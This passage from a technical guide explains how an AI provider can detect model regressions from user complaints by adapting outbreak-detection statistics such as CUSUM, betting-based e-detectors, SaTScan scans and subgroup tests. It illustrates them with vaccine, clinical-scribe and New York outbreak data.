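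This is a practical risk for AI companies because newer models make better judges. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) tested OpenAI models on their ability to find misbehaviour in conversations. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1, mainly because the stronger models missed fewer real cases. A company that always used its latest model as the judge would change the judge at about the same time as its product.

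Before switching to a new classifier, the provider can run the old and new ones on the same past reports and recalculate the baseline with the new one. The provider can also detect unannounced changes to the classifier by reclassifying the same few hundred old reports every week and checking whether the results change.

### Complaints that fit no category

Feedback topics are fairly stable from one software version to the next. For each WeChat service, Jiang and colleagues compared the fault reports from the first week after each of eight releases. The reports from any two releases were about as similar as two random halves of the reports from one release. This stability helps anyone training a classifier on old feedback, but new kinds of complaint could still have appeared. Each week had about 10,000 reports, so a severe new fault with 15 reports would barely have affected the comparison.

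Epidemiologists have the same problem with new diseases. Aronis and colleagues describe a method that compares the words in the last eight hours of chief complaints with the previous 30 days and flags unusually frequent terms for a person to investigate. Another method learns 25 permanent topics from past complaints and 25 emerging ones from recent data.

Their own system looks for patients whose findings don't fit the known diseases well. It models four respiratory viruses, plus an "other" group for everything else, and calculates each day how probable the patients' findings would be if these were the only diseases present. A day counts as unusual only if the fit is worse than on all 60 earlier days used for comparison. That would happen by chance about six times a year, so the researchers look for several unusual days in a row. In records from five Pittsburgh-area hospitals, the system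 detected a 2014 outbreak early in its course. In retrospect, the cause was very probably enterovirus D68, which was not one of the modelled viruses.

OpenAI also searches for clusters of similar feedback that its categories do not cover, according to ZenML. One cluster came from a model personality that kept mentioning goblins and trolls, a problem nobody would have created a category for in advance. The system also treats a correction such as "No, that's wrong" as negative feedback, which gave it two to three times as much data. ZenML's summary doesn't report how many clusters were false alarms.

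Sheahan had AI judges read conversations in which the user's mood had worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. The judges had no list of faults to look for, yet in one conversation they flagged that the assistant had ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of further help. Their findings also matched known differences between models, such as GPT-5 being cooler in tone than GPT-4o. This suggests that the judges respond to real differences, but it doesn't show how often they would report a change when there was none.

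The main statistical difficulty with an open-ended search is that tracking many phrases produces frequent false alarms. Suppose software tracks 1,000 phrases, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of looking alarming on a day when nothing is wrong. If the phrases vary independently, at least one will look alarming on 63% of such days. The usual protection is to choose in advance what to measure, but that would miss complaints nobody anticipated, such as those about goblins.

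### Monitoring by betting

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, offer a way around this problem. Their method can keep changing its mind about what to look for, provided that it makes each guess before it sees the next item. The procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside a calibration set of m items from before any change.
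2. Look at all the items that have arrived since monitoring began, and propose a feature that may have become more common. Express it as a score, f, between 0 and 1.
3. When the next item arrives, calculate the return, r_t, as its score minus the average score of the calibration set.
4. Update the wealth, M, which starts at zero: M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) × (1 + λ_t × r_t).
5. Raise an alarm if M_t is at least 1/α. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

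The wealth is imaginary money, as in the betting analogy for CUSUM, and the 1 in the first bracket is the gambler's new dollar for each item. Zhou and colleagues fixed λ_t, which sets the size of the bet, at 0.5. The formula is the same as in the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, except that it replaces the known likelihood ratio with a guess that the method can revise at every step.

Suppose the proposed feature is "says the model brings up irrelevant things", scored 1 for yes and 0 for no. Three of the 30 calibration complaints have it, so the average is 0.1. A new complaint with the feature has a return of 0.9 and multiplies the wealth by 1.45, while one without it has a return of −0.1 and multiplies the wealth by 0.95.

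| Complaint | Has the feature? | Return | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | +0.9 | 1.45 |
| 2 | No | −0.1 | 2.33 |
| 3 | Yes | +0.9 | 4.82 |
| 4 | Yes | +0.9 | 8.45 |
| 5 | No | −0.1 | 8.97 |
| 6 | Yes | +0.9 | 14.46 |

If about six in ten complaints continue to have the feature, the wealth passes 300 at around the 21st complaint.

Step 2 must come before step 3, because a gambler who could read the next complaint before choosing a feature would always find one that wins. If the complaint mentioned a printer, the feature would be "mentions a printer", which is probably absent from the calibration set. Each bet would multiply the wealth by 1.5, and the alarm would go off after 12 ordinary complaints. The gambler must also choose the feature without using the calibration set, or they could pick one that happens to be rare there.

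### What the false-alarm guarantee means

When nothing has changed and the calibration average is exactly right, each bet is fair, and the average wealth grows only by the new dollars. As with Lorden's guarantee for CUSUM, an alarm set to go off at 300 dollars therefore takes at least 300 items, on average, to go off by mistake. Any process with this property is called an e-detector. The guarantee holds however the gambler chooses the features, so a language model can choose them.

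The calibration average is only an estimate, so the guarantee is asymptotic. Zhou and colleagues proved that the average run length approaches at least 1/α as the calibration set grows, but they did not establish how large the set must be. They therefore ran simulations with sets of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 items. The average run length exceeded the target in nearly every setting and fell short only with 10 calibration items and a target of 10,000. Their experiments used 30 items.

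A provider should be careful with that number, because it is an average over many randomly drawn calibration sets, and a provider would normally draw one and keep it. In the example above, suppose the true share of complaints with the feature is 15%. A calibration sample of 30 would contain three or fewer such complaints about a third of the time. The bets would then favour the gambler, whose wealth would tend to grow by about 1% per complaint even without a regression.

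The run length is also measured in complaints, not days. With 1,000 complaints a day, a threshold of 300 guarantees only about seven hours between false alarms. Limiting false alarms to one a year requires a threshold of 365,000. In the example, this higher threshold increases the detection delay from 21 complaints to only about 55, but with the unlucky calibration set, a false alarm would typically come within a day. A provider with a large archive of complaints should use thousands of calibration items, although the cost of labelling them with a language model grows in proportion.

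The software that scores the items must not change either, but Zhou and colleagues warn that a company selling access to a language model may switch versions or hardware without notice. They had the model label each item separately. They also repeated any failed request, because filling the gaps with a default answer could create a false trend if failures became more common.

### Tests on reviews, birds and medical notes

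Zhou and colleagues tested several ways of proposing features. One converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then estimates when a change occurred and trains a simple classifier to separate earlier items from later ones. Another uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to list key phrases for each item. It then groups the phrases into topics, finds the topics that have shifted most and turns them into yes-or-no questions. An ensemble averages the wealth of these two methods, which preserves the guarantee.

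They compared these adaptive monitors with fixed ones, which measure the same thing throughout. One fixed monitor measured distance from a typical earlier item. Others measured similarity to a written description of either the real change or an unrelated one. An "oracle" monitor used the true average difference between the old and new data, which is unavailable in practice.

| Data | Change | Fastest adaptive monitors |
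|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | Language-model questions, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then language-model questions |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then language-model questions |
| Clinical notes | Update to an AI scribe | Ensemble and embeddings |

The researchers plotted detection delay against the target run length. They measured delay as the number of items after the change, capped at 300 for reviews and photographs and 150 for notes. On the reviews, the language-model questions were only slightly slower than the oracle. The fixed monitor was surprisingly slow, even though its designers had given it a description of the real change. It can be hard to write a sentence whose embedding points in the right direction.

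The clinical test most closely resembles an AI provider's problem. An AI scribe drafts a doctor's notes, and the doctor corrects them. The researchers collected rheumatology notes at the University of California, San Francisco, from the 60 days before and the 60 days after the vendor updated the model on February 25, 2026. Each item consisted of the differences between the draft and the signed note. The vendor disclosed only the update's date and its aim of improving rheumatology notes.

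All the adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than the fixed ones. Embeddings did better here than the language-model questions, probably because the update altered the whole structure of the drafts instead of one or two features. But the hospital's AI team found the questions more useful, because the answers showed what had changed. For example, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical material fell from 93% to 60% in one run. Many of the doctors also said the new notes had less unnecessary information.

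The update was therefore an improvement, at least in this respect. The method detects any change, so someone still has to decide whether it is a regression. The other tests also used very large changes, which the researchers created by resampling. A regression that raised a complaint from 1% to 2% of the total would take far longer to detect.

The median run on clinical notes cost $13.59 in language-model fees for at most 250 notes, or at least five cents a note. At that price, a provider with thousands of complaints a day would probably run the monitor on a sample.

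### Complaints instead of a full stream of outputs

The hospital had a record of every edit, whether or not the doctor complained. Complaints come from a small, self-selected share of conversations, which can make a new fault easier to find. Suppose a service has a million conversations and 299 complaints a day, and a new fault affects one conversation in 1,000. If 2% of the affected users report it, they add 20 complaints. The fault then accounts for 0.1% of conversations but 6% of complaints. However, a fault that users don't notice will show up only in the full set of conversations. Dai and colleagues similarly expect individual reports to reveal different things from Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping whole batches of Claude conversations by topic.

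When applied to complaints, the betting method tests for a change in their mix, not in their number. It would miss a regression that doubled every kind of complaint equally. It may also raise an alarm when nothing has become worse. Suppose 10 of 100 daily complaints are about tone, and engineers fix a bug, which halves the other 90. Complaints about tone then rise from 10% to 18% of the total, although their number hasn't changed. A provider would therefore need a CUSUM on the counts as well.

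Like CUSUM's guarantee, this one holds only if the items are independent. It also requires the mix of complaints to stay stable when the product hasn't changed, but a news story or a school holiday can change the mix.

A staged release would solve much of this problem. Earlier betting methods compared two parallel streams, but most monitors have only one, so Zhou and colleagues developed a method for a single stream. A provider that gives an update to a random half of its users has two streams. It can pair each complaint about the new version with one about the old version from the same day, and use the difference between their scores as the return on the bet. News and holidays affect both groups, and if the two groups are equally willing to report each kind of problem, the bets are fair without a calibration set. Once everyone has the update, the provider has no comparison group and must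 rely on old complaints again.

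## Finding the affected users with scan statistics and subgroup tests

CUSUM and the betting tests can detect a change in complaints, but a provider also needs to know which users the fault affects. Knowing this helps engineers find the cause, and looking for the affected group can reveal faults too small to show up in the total. If the earlier guess about complaint rates is right, Anthropic's routing error would at first have raised total complaints by only 7%, but misrouted requests would have accounted for about 15 of every 200 complaints instead of the usual one or two.

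Sorting complaints by server might have exposed the error within days, but nobody knew in advance to do that. Epidemiologists have the same problem, because an outbreak can start in any neighbourhood, cover any area and last any number of days. Many use a scan statistic, which searches a large number of groups and time windows for the one with the most surprising excess of cases.

### How a scan works

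*A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues, 2005) describes each window as a cylinder whose base is a circle on the map and whose height is a number of days. In the paper's New York City system, the circles range from a single ZIP code to a radius of 5 km, and the heights from one to seven days. Every cylinder ends on the current day because the aim is to find ongoing outbreaks. The free program SaTScan can search thousands or millions of these overlapping windows.

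For each window, the program compares the observed number of cases, c, with the expected number, μ. If C is the total number of cases inside and outside the window, the score is:

log likelihood ratio = c × ln(c ÷ μ) + (C − c) × ln((C − c) ÷ (C − μ))

The first term measures the excess inside the window, and the second measures the corresponding shortfall outside it. A scan for outbreaks considers only windows with more cases than expected.

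Suppose a provider receives 200 reports of stray foreign characters in 30 days. One window covers the last six days for a group of servers that handles a quarter of all conversations. That is a quarter of the traffic for a fifth of the time, or 5% of all conversations, so the provider would expect 10 of the 200 reports to fall in this window. It contains 30:

30 × ln(30 ÷ 10) + 170 × ln(170 ÷ 190) = 32.96 − 18.91 = 14.05

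A log likelihood ratio of 14.05 means the data are about 1.3 million times as probable with a higher report rate inside the window as with the same rate everywhere. This figure exaggerates the evidence because the formula uses the rates that best fit the data and the program picked the window with the highest score.

To correct for both, the program simulates 999 sets of 200 reports, scattered at random in proportion to the number of conversations. It runs the same search on each set and records the highest score. If the real data score higher than all 999 simulations, they rank first out of 1,000, and the p-value is:

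p = rank ÷ (number of simulations + 1) = 1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.001

Epidemiologists usually convert the p-value into a recurrence interval, 1 ÷ p. If the provider runs the scan once a day and nothing is wrong, it should expect a result as extreme as p = 0.001 once every 1,000 days. The usual scientific threshold of p = 0.05 would produce a false alarm every 20 days for each type of complaint.

The recurrence interval differs from the average run length because false alarms come in bunches. Today's scan uses mostly the same data as yesterday's, so a chance cluster often triggers the alarm several days in a row. The gaps between bunches are therefore longer than the recurrence interval.

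### Scanning without population data

The example used the number of conversations on each group of servers. Health departments often have no equivalent figure, since nobody knows how many people would go to a particular hospital if they fell ill. Kulldorff and colleagues designed the space-time permutation scan for this situation. It calculates the expected count from the cases alone:

expected count = group's reports over the whole period × everyone's reports on those days ÷ all reports

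Here is how the 200 reports might divide up:

| | First 24 days | Last 6 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This group of servers | 35 | 30 | 65 |
| All other servers | 108 | 27 | 135 |
| Total | 143 | 57 | 200 |

The expected count is now 65 × 57 ÷ 200, or 18.5. In each simulation, the program shuffles the dates among the reports, so every group and every day keeps its total. A group that always complains a lot will not trigger an alarm, and neither will a day on which everyone complains more. This would remove much of the effect of publicity if the news reached all groups equally.

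Leaving out the conversation counts weakens the evidence. The fault raised both totals, so the scan compares the same 30 reports with an expected 18.5 instead of 10. For this one window, the probability of seeing 30 or more reports by chance is about 1 in 11 million with the conversation counts and about 1 in 6,600 without them. A search through thousands of windows could easily produce a 1-in-6,600 result by chance. Kulldorff and colleagues expect the ordinary scan to do better when good population data exist. An AI provider has such data and should normally use them, with a separate adjustment for groups that always complain more.

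The permutation scan also cannot detect a rise that happens everywhere at once, because it measures only changes in each group's share of reports. It would probably have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which reached all users within two days. A provider would still need CUSUM to detect that kind of regression.

For the same reason, a fall in reports from one place can look like a rise in another. When Kulldorff and colleagues first tried the method in New York, some hospitals had sent incomplete data without anyone noticing, and the scan produced several highly significant false signals. If the feedback button in a provider's phone app broke, website users would look like a cluster.

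Using last week's count for each group as the expected count can produce false alarms, because a single day's count in a small area is very noisy and this approach treats it as exact. When Kulldorff and colleagues tried this on a year of visits for diarrhoea, they got at least one "statistically significant" outbreak on each of the 365 days.

### Scanning a tree of complaints

A tree-based scan searches a hierarchy of outcomes instead of a map. It is useful for monitoring drug and vaccine safety because a side effect may appear as one specific diagnosis or as a group of related ones. With user reports, it is similarly unclear how broad a category to count.

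Suppose "forgets instructions" has three subcategories, for forgotten formats, forgotten facts and forgotten prohibitions. Out of 200 reports, the provider expects four in each and receives 8, 9 and 10. Their scores are 1.6, 2.4 and 3.3, which are all low. In the parent category, the provider expects 12 reports and receives 27, which gives a score of 7.5. If the fault affected only forgotten formats, that subcategory would score higher than the parent.

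The scan tests every branch and keeps the one with the highest score. It then compares that score with the highest score across the tree in each simulation, so the p-value accounts for the number of branches tested. The provider has to classify each complaint at the most detailed level, but doesn't have to choose in advance which level to test.

### Replacing the map with attributes of the service

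The formula does not require a map. Levin-Rector, Kulldorff and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan*, explain how New York's health department looks for outbreaks of particular *Salmonella* strains by giving each strain arbitrary coordinates. An AI provider could scan the attributes of its service in a similar way.

A geographical scan joins nearby places into larger windows because infections often have a local source. For an AI service, "near" should mean likely to share a fault:

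| Attribute | Values that could count as near |
|---|---|
| Model version | Consecutive releases |
| Server type | Servers with the same chip, compiler or configuration |
| Region | Places served by the same data centre, even if they are far apart |
| Language | Languages with the same script |
| Product | Products that share a system prompt or code |
| Task | Tasks on the same branch of a tree, such as all kinds of coding |

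SaTScan can already handle such relationships. Since version 10, it has let users supply a network of connected locations, which New York uses to keep clusters from stretching across rivers. *Maximum linkage space-time permutation scan statistics for disease outbreak detection* (Costa and Kulldorff, 2014) builds windows from a similar graph of connections and lets a cluster change shape from day to day.

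But more flexible windows are not always better. Levin-Rector and colleagues warn that a scan with no penalty for odd shapes tends to link scattered areas that happen to have high counts. A provider whose scan allowed any combination of servers, languages and tasks would have the same problem, and might find a "cluster" of Portuguese legal questions and Korean poetry with no plausible common cause.

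A scan can use only recorded attributes. In September 2015, a New York epidemiologist noticed that one patient with Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia caused by bacteria in water systems, worked on the same block where another patient lived. The automated scan flagged the cluster two days later. The source was a cooling tower at a workplace, and the health department then added patients' work addresses to the scan (Fitzhenry, Weiss and colleagues, 2017, *Legionnaires’ Disease Outbreaks and Cooling Towers, New York City, New York, USA*).

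For an AI provider, the server is probably the attribute most like a work address. Users don't know which server answered them, so the feedback system has to attach the server's identity automatically. It should record the server that produced the bad response, not the one in use when the user complained. It may also need the same attributes for ordinary conversations to calculate the expected counts.

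Different attributes can reveal different outbreaks. Kulldorff and colleagues scanned one year of diarrhoea visits twice, by the patient's home and by the hospital. At a threshold of one expected false signal a year for each scan, they found two signals by home and six by hospital, and no home signal matched a hospital signal. Most of the signals still seemed to be connected with the same citywide outbreaks of rotavirus and norovirus. The strongest signal by home, on February 9, 2002, was 63 visits in two days, compared with an expected 34.7. It came the day before a sharp citywide rise.

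### New York City's daily scans

In February 2014, New York City began scanning daily for clusters of 35 diseases that doctors and laboratories must report. Most of the reports were laboratory diagnoses, which are more specific than the complaints used in syndromic surveillance. The system's greatest success, described in *Daily Reportable Disease Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection, New York City* (Greene, Peterson and colleagues, 2016), came on Friday, July 17, 2015, when it flagged eight cases of Legionnaires' disease in the South Bronx, with a recurrence interval of 500 days. Staff investigating individual cases noticed the increase on Monday, and a hospital nurse called about it on Tuesday.

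The outbreak grew to 138 cases and 16 deaths, the second largest of its kind in the United States. Investigators sampled the hotel cooling tower responsible on July 29. Cleaning began two days later, and DNA tests confirmed the tower as the source on August 12. The scan gained at most three days, and cleaning still began two weeks after the alarm.

The table compares this with other outbreaks in the city.

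| Outbreak | Cases when flagged | Recurrence interval | Time gained by the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shigellosis, Brooklyn, November 2014 | 9 | 333 days | Unknown, since only the scan found it |
| Legionnaires' disease, South Bronx, July 2015 | 8 | 500 days | Up to 3 days |
| Legionnaires' disease, Bronx, September 2015 | 10 | Not given | None (2 days behind an epidemiologist) |
| Salmonellosis, May 2019 | 5 | 2.3 years | 9 days before the laboratory identified the strain |

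The scan was most useful for shigellosis, an intestinal infection, because the department doesn't routinely investigate individual cases and had no other way to notice the cluster early. Legionnaires' disease is a harder test because staff investigate every case. The city had four community outbreaks in the first two years of scanning. The scan found two first, an epidemiologist found one, and an older method that compares the last four weeks with previous years found the other.

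*Salmonellosis Outbreak Detected by Automated Spatiotemporal Analysis* (Latash, Greene and colleagues, 2020) reports that the scan flagged the 2019 outbreak two days after the third case report, whereas five previous outbreaks had taken a median of 13 days. By the next day, interviewers knew that three of the first five patients had eaten food from the same grocery store, and the laboratory later found the outbreak strain in one patient's leftover chicken. The comparison with earlier outbreaks somewhat overstates the scan's advantage, since it sets one success against outbreaks that were not all local. One came from frozen tuna and another from chicken livers that sickened people in several places.

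With a threshold of 100 days, the New York scans produced about 28 distinct signals a year, which staff considered manageable. A one-year threshold would have reduced this to 18, and a 30-day threshold would have raised it to 70. Greene and colleagues name four clusters that led to investigations but don't say how many of the signals were real outbreaks.

By simple arithmetic, the department's 38 daily analyses should have produced about 139 signals a year by chance. There were probably fewer because some of the diseases were too rare to form clusters, and because the department counted each cluster only once, even if it triggered the alarm on many days.

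Some statistically strong clusters were real but unimportant. One giardiasis cluster, with a recurrence interval of 1,000 days, consisted of six members of one household who had caught the infection abroad. For some diseases, the department now counts only one case per household. An AI provider could similarly count each customer company once, so that one firm's badly configured software would not look like a regression.

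The reverse also happened during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Detecting COVID-19 Clusters at High Spatiotemporal Resolution, New York City* (Greene, Peterson and colleagues, 2021) reports that a cluster of six patients in June 2020 led investigators to a gathering that two of them had attended. The cluster's recurrence interval was one day, meaning that chance alone would produce one as strong almost every day. Investigators found no such link in about 65 other clusters. New Jersey also had mixed results with Legionnaires' disease. *Development and Evaluation of Statewide Prospective Spatiotemporal Legionellosis Cluster Surveillance, New Jersey* (Gleason and Ross, 2022) reports that scans found three community clusters that the state investigated, but investigators found no common source for the smaller ones.

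### Scans of vague symptoms

Scans have done much worse on the vague complaints that syndromic surveillance uses. *Evaluating real-time syndromic surveillance signals from ambulatory care data in four states* (2010) describes a trial of the permutation scan in four American metropolitan areas. The scan produced 17 distinct signals. Two were real clusters of chickenpox, neither of any public health interest, and six more were plausible but unconfirmed. The scan detected none of the 124 clusters of illness that traditional surveillance found in the same period. Many of those clusters were small, and the participating clinics covered only part of the population.

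In *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, Mathes, Lall and colleagues (2017) added 120 artificial local outbreaks to New York's emergency-department records. With specificity set at 95%, an ordinary spatial scan detected 3% of them and the permutation scan detected none. The outbreaks were hard to detect because a typical one added only about two respiratory visits a day in each affected ZIP code, where the usual number was four and the standard deviation was five.

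Rarity explains much of the difference. New York had 434 cases of Legionnaires' disease in a year, but almost 800 respiratory visits to emergency departments every day. Eight cases of Legionnaires' disease in one neighbourhood therefore stand out in a way that eight extra respiratory visits do not. For the same reason, a provider can expect more from a scan of "Thai characters in an English answer" than from a scan of all thumbs-down ratings.

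### Testing for over-represented groups

A scan looks for a group whose complaints have recently risen. Dai and colleagues instead test whether any group files far more than its share of reports, which could reveal a fault that has harmed that group since launch. A larger share of reports indicates greater harm only if the provider can put a limit on how much the report-to-incidence ratio differs between groups.

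They tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people by age, by sex and by both together, which gave 29 groups with recorded vaccinations. For each group, they tested whether its share of reports was more than twice its share of vaccinated people. The betting version works like the monitor designed by Zhou and colleagues, except that each group has its own wealth, which starts at one dollar and then changes only through the bets. The return on each bet is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if not, minus twice the group's share of vaccinated people. The test adjusts the size of the bet, λ, after each report. It flags a group when its wealth reaches the number of groups divided by the acceptable risk of error, which is $290 for 29 groups and a risk of 10%.

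The 10% is the chance that the test will ever wrongly flag any group, however long it runs. CUSUM instead limits how often false alarms occur, so some will occur eventually.

Dai and colleagues ran the test on the reports in the order they arrived. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8, two days before American regulators authorised a vaccine for ages 12 to 15. With a threshold of three times a group's share instead of twice, the test flagged the young men after 80 reports, on April 5.

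The US Food and Drug Administration added a warning about myocarditis to the vaccines' fact sheets in late June 2021, about three months after the test's first flag. The test would not have saved all of that time, because a warning requires a medical review as well as a statistical signal, and doctors had already begun to publish individual cases early in the year.

The experiment was also retrospective. Dai and colleagues selected reports that mentioned myocarditis, but in early 2021 someone would first have had to suspect it. They suggest that the published cases could have prompted someone to look for it. The government's data gave vaccination rates by age and by sex but not by both, so the researchers estimated each combined group's share by multiplying the two figures. They could not test ethnic groups because the reports did not record ethnicity.

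The order in which reports arrive also affects how soon a test flags a group. Dai and colleagues shuffled the reports 100 times, and the betting test flagged a group by the 100th report in about 80 of those trials. A faster test, whose guarantee is only approximate, did so in all 100.

The choice of factor can matter far more than it did for the vaccines. In a second experiment, Dai and colleagues used American mortgage records to simulate complaints from rejected applicants, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They assumed that applicants with healthier finances were more likely to complain. The betting test flagged its first group after an average of 638 reports with a factor of 1.2, but needed about 16,000 with a factor of 1.8. They recommend starting with a small factor and raising it, which is mathematically valid without further correction.

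A provider would need to adapt the test to detect regressions, because the vaccine carried its risk from the first dose, whereas a regression begins on a particular day. If the test had already run for months when the regression began, most of the imaginary money could be gone, and the test would be slow to recover. The provider could restart the test with every update, or add a new dollar for each report, as Zhou and colleagues do.

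### The cost of searching many groups

If a provider tests 1,000 groups instead of one, it has 1,000 times as many chances of a false alarm. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk by the number of groups, so each group must reach 1,000 times as much wealth. Because wealth grows by multiplication when a group really is over-represented, reaching this higher threshold takes only a limited number of extra reports.

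Suppose a group makes up 8% of users but files half of all reports, and the test uses a factor of two. With λ fixed at 1, each report from the group multiplies the test's wealth by 1.84, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.84. On average, wealth grows by about 24% per report.

| Groups tested | Wealth needed | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 11 |
| 29 | $290 | 26 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | 42 |
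| 46,656 | $466,560 | 60 |

The last row shows the number of groups a provider gets from six attributes with five values each, if a group can either require one value of an attribute or allow any value. Searching all of these groups takes fewer than six times as many reports as testing one group.

In general, the correction adds ln(number of groups) divided by the average growth in log wealth per report. The same logarithm appears in the formula for CUSUM's delay. In the vaccine data, Dai and colleagues found that the correction made little difference to how soon the tests raised an alarm.

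The objection that they already knew to look for myocarditis is also weaker because the evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the required wealth. Testing 1,000 symptoms in each of the 29 groups would have raised the required wealth from $290 to $290,000, which takes about 2.2 times as much evidence. At a steady rate of growth, that is roughly 135 reports instead of 61. The number of myocarditis reports passed 135 between April 20 and May 8, still well before the official warning.

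The size of the affected group matters much more than the number of groups tested. Suppose an affected group files four times its share of reports, and the test again uses 29 groups and a factor of two. The test needs about 56 reports in total if the group makes up 10% of users, but about 715 if it makes up 1%, because most reports then come from other people and provide little information about the group. In a category with 20 reports a day, collecting enough reports would take about three days for the larger group and five weeks for the smaller one.

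## Measured performance of outbreak detectors

Epidemiologists have tested their detectors on artificial outbreaks, on records of past epidemics and in daily use. The best detectors caught nearly every outbreak in some tests and about half in others. In daily use, their alarms have seldom revealed an outbreak that doctors had not already reported.

### Artificial outbreaks in Seattle

Jackson and colleagues took the 2004 counts from nine emergency departments and added 310 artificial outbreaks, one at a time, with start dates throughout the year. Each outbreak added 5 to 50 cases in total over 1 to 32 days. Its cases followed the time pattern of a real epidemic, such as the one caused by the 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union. Each of the six detectors had a threshold that gave one alarm every 100 days on the original counts.

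| Detector | Outbreaks detected |
|---|---|
| Regression model with three years of data | 54% |
| EWMA with 90% of the weight on today | 45% |
| EWMA with 40% of the weight on today | 41% |
| C2 | 39% |
| C3 | 36% |
| C1 | 34% |

Random alarms at the same rate would have caught about 10% of these outbreaks, mostly the long ones. The regression model may have ranked first because it was the only detector that adjusted for the day of the week, and all the series varied strongly by weekday.

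Even the regression model reliably detected only large, sudden rises. In a series that averaged 35 visits a day, it detected 84% of one-day doublings but only 46% of one-day rises of 57%. When the 35 extra visits from a doubling were spread over two days, it detected 55–74% of the outbreaks, depending on their shape.

The regression model detected 85% of outbreaks in the quietest series, which averaged 2 visits a day, but only 28% in the busiest, which averaged 60. The weakest detector found 11% in the busiest series, hardly better than chance. The outbreaks were the same size in every series, but ordinary daily variation was ten times as large in the busiest one. The table's third column shows how far 20 extra cases on one day would stand out in each series.

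| Average visits per day | Standard deviation | 20 extra cases, in standard deviations | 50% rise, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 12.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 35 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 16.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The last column resembles most AI regressions more closely. If an update makes 1% of answers worse, a service with more traffic gets more extra complaints, so a high baseline helps detection. The benefit levels off between 35 and 60 visits because of overdispersion. The third column applies to a fault confined to one customer, which adds roughly the same number of reports however many the provider receives.

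The Seattle test also underestimates how well a detector would do on a lasting AI model regression. Each artificial outbreak had a fixed number of cases, so longer outbreaks had fewer cases per day, and 50 cases over 32 days is fewer than two a day. An AI model regression keeps producing complaints at the same rate until someone fixes it. If a 57% rise lasted, and each day gave an independent 46% chance of an alarm, the statistical regression model would detect it within three days 84% of the time.

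### Speed and false alarms in England and Korea

English officials wanted to know whether RAMMIE, their daily method, was better than the alternatives. Noufaily and colleagues simulated 100 seven-year records for each of 16 types of series, which together represented the thousands of series the officials monitor. They added outbreaks of four sizes, lasting about three weeks on average, to the final year. The comparison included EARS-NB, a fourth EARS algorithm, which uses the negative binomial model.

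| Detector | Days without an outbreak that were correctly quiet | Average time between false-alarm days |
|---|---|---|
| Farrington Flexible | 98.1% | 53 days |
| EARS-NB | 96.9% | 32 days |
| RAMMIE | 95.3% | 21 days |
| C1 | 92.2% | 13 days |
| C2 | 83.4% | 6 days |
| C3 | 81.2% | 5 days |

Among the three detectors with the fewest false alarms, RAMMIE raised at least one alarm in the most outbreaks, and its first alarm typically came two or three days before the others'. Farrington Flexible detected the fewest outbreaks, although the difference nearly disappeared for the largest ones. Once Farrington Flexible had detected an outbreak, it raised alarms on more of the remaining days than RAMMIE did.

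RAMMIE had about two and a half times as many false-alarm days as Farrington Flexible, so a lower threshold may explain some of its speed, but probably not most of it. By the formula for CUSUM's delay, allowing 2.5 times as many false alarms reduces the evidence needed for an alarm by ln(2.5), or about 0.9 units, which saves less than half a day when reports rise from 20 to 30 a day. Noufaily and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to smoothing. RAMMIE used daily counts, while the other two, designed for weekly data, used seven-day totals that diluted the first days of an outbreak. A provider could therefore analyse daily counts, as RAMMIE does, and set a stricter threshold.

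All the positive predictive values in this study exceeded 97%, but Noufaily and colleagues consider them uninformative because every simulated series contained exactly one outbreak. RAMMIE would still have raised false alarms on about 15 days in the 49 weeks tested.

*A Simulation-Based Study on the Comparison of Statistical and Time Series Forecasting* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2018) tested detectors on 4,200 simulated weekly series to address a similar question for the Korean disease control agency. The best version of CUSUM had a sensitivity of 77%, but only 36% of its alarms were real. Holt-Winters, a forecasting method that tracks trends and seasons, had a sensitivity of 31%, and 94% of its alarms were real. C3 had the best balance between the two measures, although it had the most false alarms in the English study.

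These rankings conflict partly because neither study set the detectors to the same false-alarm rate, whereas Jackson and colleagues did. Comparing methods at their usual settings largely compares their thresholds. A provider choosing between detectors should first adjust them to give equal numbers of false alarms on its own past data.

Accounting for growth reduced false alarms in both studies. RAMMIE originally had no term for a long-term trend, and it raised many more false alarms on some rising series until Noufaily and colleagues added one. When Yang and colleagues added a trend to CUSUM's expected counts, its specificity (the share of quiet periods with no alarm) rose by 33 percentage points. Few disease series grow as fast as the user base of a popular AI product, so an AI provider that ignored growth would probably get even more false alarms.

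### Real epidemics

Watkins and colleagues tested detectors on the 15 outbreaks of Ross River virus that two epidemiologists had identified in Western Australia's records, rather than on artificial outbreaks, whose size and shape researchers choose. They compared the EARS detectors with a negative binomial CUSUM at two false-alarm rates.

| Detector | Found, with one false alarm every 6 months | Of those, found in the first week | Found, with one false alarm every 3 years |
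|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 8 of 15 | 2 | 4 of 15 |
| C2 | 8 of 15 | 5 | 6 of 15 |
| C3 | 9 of 15 | 6 | 7 of 15 |
| CUSUM, 7-day baseline | 13 of 15 | 6 | 12 of 15 |
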